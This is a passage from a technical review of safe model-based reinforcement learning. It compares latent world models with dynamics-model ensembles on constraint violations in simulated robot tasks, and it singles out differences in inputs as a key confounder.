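SafeDreamer had the lower test cost on five of the seven tasks, but it earned almost no reward on three of those five. A robot can avoid most hazards by staying where it starts, so a cost of zero means little unless the robot also does its task. Latyshev and colleagues say that SafeDreamer could not begin collecting data on the Ant task, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and Ant episodes may end sooner. However, the published results include a training cost for SafeDreamer on that task, and it is unclear what this figure measures.

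SPOWL clearly did better on two tasks, the easier goal task and box-pushing, with more reward and a lower test cost on both. However, the test costs vary a lot. SafeDreamer's 10.3 on the easier goal task has a spread of ±9.5, and the results don't list the number of runs.

Neither agent was safe while learning. On the harder goal task, SafeDreamer's test cost was zero, but its training cost totaled about 110,000 over 5 million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may also violate constraints early in training.

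SafeDreamer's poor result on the easier goal task also conflicts with the near-zero cost that Huang and colleagues report for their method. Different inputs may be one reason. Both tests used "vector input", but Huang and colleagues changed the list of numbers that describes each scene to make it easier to model, while Latyshev and colleagues used lidar, so the agents may have received quite different information.

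SPOWL uses ensembles only to estimate costs and values. All of these networks receive predictions from the same dynamics model, so they may all miss an error in the predicted movement. Training the policy with the highest cost estimate generally improved safety, but on the harder goal task and box-pushing it reduced reward without making the agent safer. Latyshev and colleagues chose the average estimate from five networks. They did not test SPOWL against an ensemble of dynamics models.

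### Four models with one planner

The experiment in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. A simulated robot with lidar had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Wang trained four kinds of model on the same 200 episodes and gave each the same planner, which compared 50 plans of ten steps. The results cover four training runs with 50 test episodes each.

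| Model | Prediction error after ten steps | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 0.72 | 12% |
| Single network | 1.47 | 14% |
| Single network that corrects a physics formula | 1.18 | 18% |
| Average of three networks that correct a physics formula | 0.90 | 38% |

The gap between the RSSM and the ensemble is too large to be due to chance. But the planner used only the ensemble's average prediction, not the disagreement between members, which is the main reason to use an ensemble for safety. The planner's basic objective was only to finish each plan close to the goal with modest actions. A penalty for danger was optional, and Wang studied it in a separate experiment. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well each model predicts collisions.

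The models' inputs seem to have differed as well. According to the appendix, the ensemble's members predict from the robot's position and motion, while the RSSM receives lidar readings and can remember earlier ones, which helps when obstacles move. Oddly, averaging three networks gave more accurate predictions than a single network but twice the collision rate. When Wang trained a policy in each model instead of planning, the average rewards of all four models were within 0.4 of each other, whereas with the planner the ensemble's reward had been 2.5 below the RSSM's.

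In the separate experiment, Wang added different penalties to the planner's objective. Penalising the model's uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, while penalising closeness to the obstacles' current positions lowered it to 1%. The starting rate of 26% doesn't match any of the four models in the table, so it is unclear which one the planner used.

Wang attributes this to uncertainty and danger occurring in different places. Once the robot has seen a moving obstacle, the model can predict the obstacle's path well, so the ensemble members agree even when a collision is close. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and it was slightly negative near moving obstacles.

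Wang's result is a good argument against using disagreement as the only danger signal. If every ensemble member predicts a crash into a wall straight ahead, disagreement is low even though the situation is dangerous. But UPSi, Dyna-SAuR and UNISafe all check for predicted unsafe states as well as for disagreement, so the result doesn't count directly against them.

### Ensembles with and without pessimism

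Comparisons within one family keep more conditions equal. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents SBSRL, an ensemble method that plans cautiously across several sampled models. SBSRL met its safety limits in every training episode. MBPO, which also uses an ensemble but is not pessimistic about safety, exceeded the limits on some tasks. SBSRL's neural-network version first trains its model on data collected in advance, because an untrained model would be too unreliable to keep the agent safe.

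*ActSafe* has a similar result for Gaussian processes, which estimate their own uncertainty. On two simple tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the cautious agent had no safety costs while exploring. A version that planned with the average prediction had safety costs but ended with a higher reward. The closest equivalent for latent models is the test of UNISafe, where adding an ensemble to a latent safety filter reduced failures but left more tasks unfinished.

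These results suggest that pessimism about uncertain predictions can prevent violations. They don't show whether an ensemble of ordinary dynamics models would do better or worse than an RSSM.

### Inputs as the main confounder

The table below compares the main methods. The fourth column shows whether the part that detects danger has to learn from recorded violations.

| Method | Main input | Source of uncertainty | Needs recorded failures? | What the tests counted |
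|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding | Images, or numbers in one task | Sampled futures from one RSSM | Yes | Violations in training and in test episodes |
| SafeDreamer | Images | No epistemic estimate | Yes | Mainly cost per test episode |
| LAMBDA | Images | Five sampled versions of an RSSM | Yes | Cost per test episode and unsafe training steps |
| UNISafe | Images | Ensemble that predicts latent states | Helpful but not essential | Failed episodes with a trained filter |
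| SPOWL | Lidar and body measurements | Several cost and value networks | Yes | Cost per test episode and training cost |
| SMBPO | Physical state | Average over an ensemble | No | Training violations |
| Robust planner (Liu and colleagues) | Coordinates of robot and objects | Worst prediction in an ensemble | Yes | Violations in the first 10,000 training steps |
| UPSi | Physical state | Ensemble disagreement and noise | No | Training violations |
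| Dyna-SAuR | Physical state | Ensemble disagreement | No | Training failures after initial data collection |

The RSSM methods mostly learned from images, while the ensembles of ordinary dynamics models all received physical quantities, so it is hard to tell whether the type of model explains the difference in violations. An agent with a camera has to learn to recognise and remember hazards, while one that receives its exact position can apply the designer's rule from the start. The image-based agent could therefore have more violations even if its dynamics model were just as good.

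In LatentSafe's simplest test, this effect was small, with slightly more crashes when the agent used images than when it used the true state. The tasks can also favour the image-based agents, since many of the ensemble tests used walking robots that fall over easily, while most of the Safety Gym tests used robots that can stop.

The type of input may even determine which type of latent model works best. When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss from SafeDreamer on an image-based task, its safety violations did not fall. When Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL, which receives lidar readings, safety did not improve and reward dropped. A likely reason is that an encoder must learn to find hazards among thousands of pixels, whereas lidar readings already contain the distances to them. But the two agents differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct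 test.

To compare the two families fairly, researchers could give an RSSM and an ensemble the same physical measurements, including enough past readings for the ensemble to make up for its lack of memory. Both would use the same planner, rule for unsafe states and cost limit, and the researchers would count every violation from the first training step. The result might not carry over to images, where the ensemble would have to predict latent states. Berger and colleagues found that in this setting, an ensemble's members can agree while the rollout drifts away from reality.
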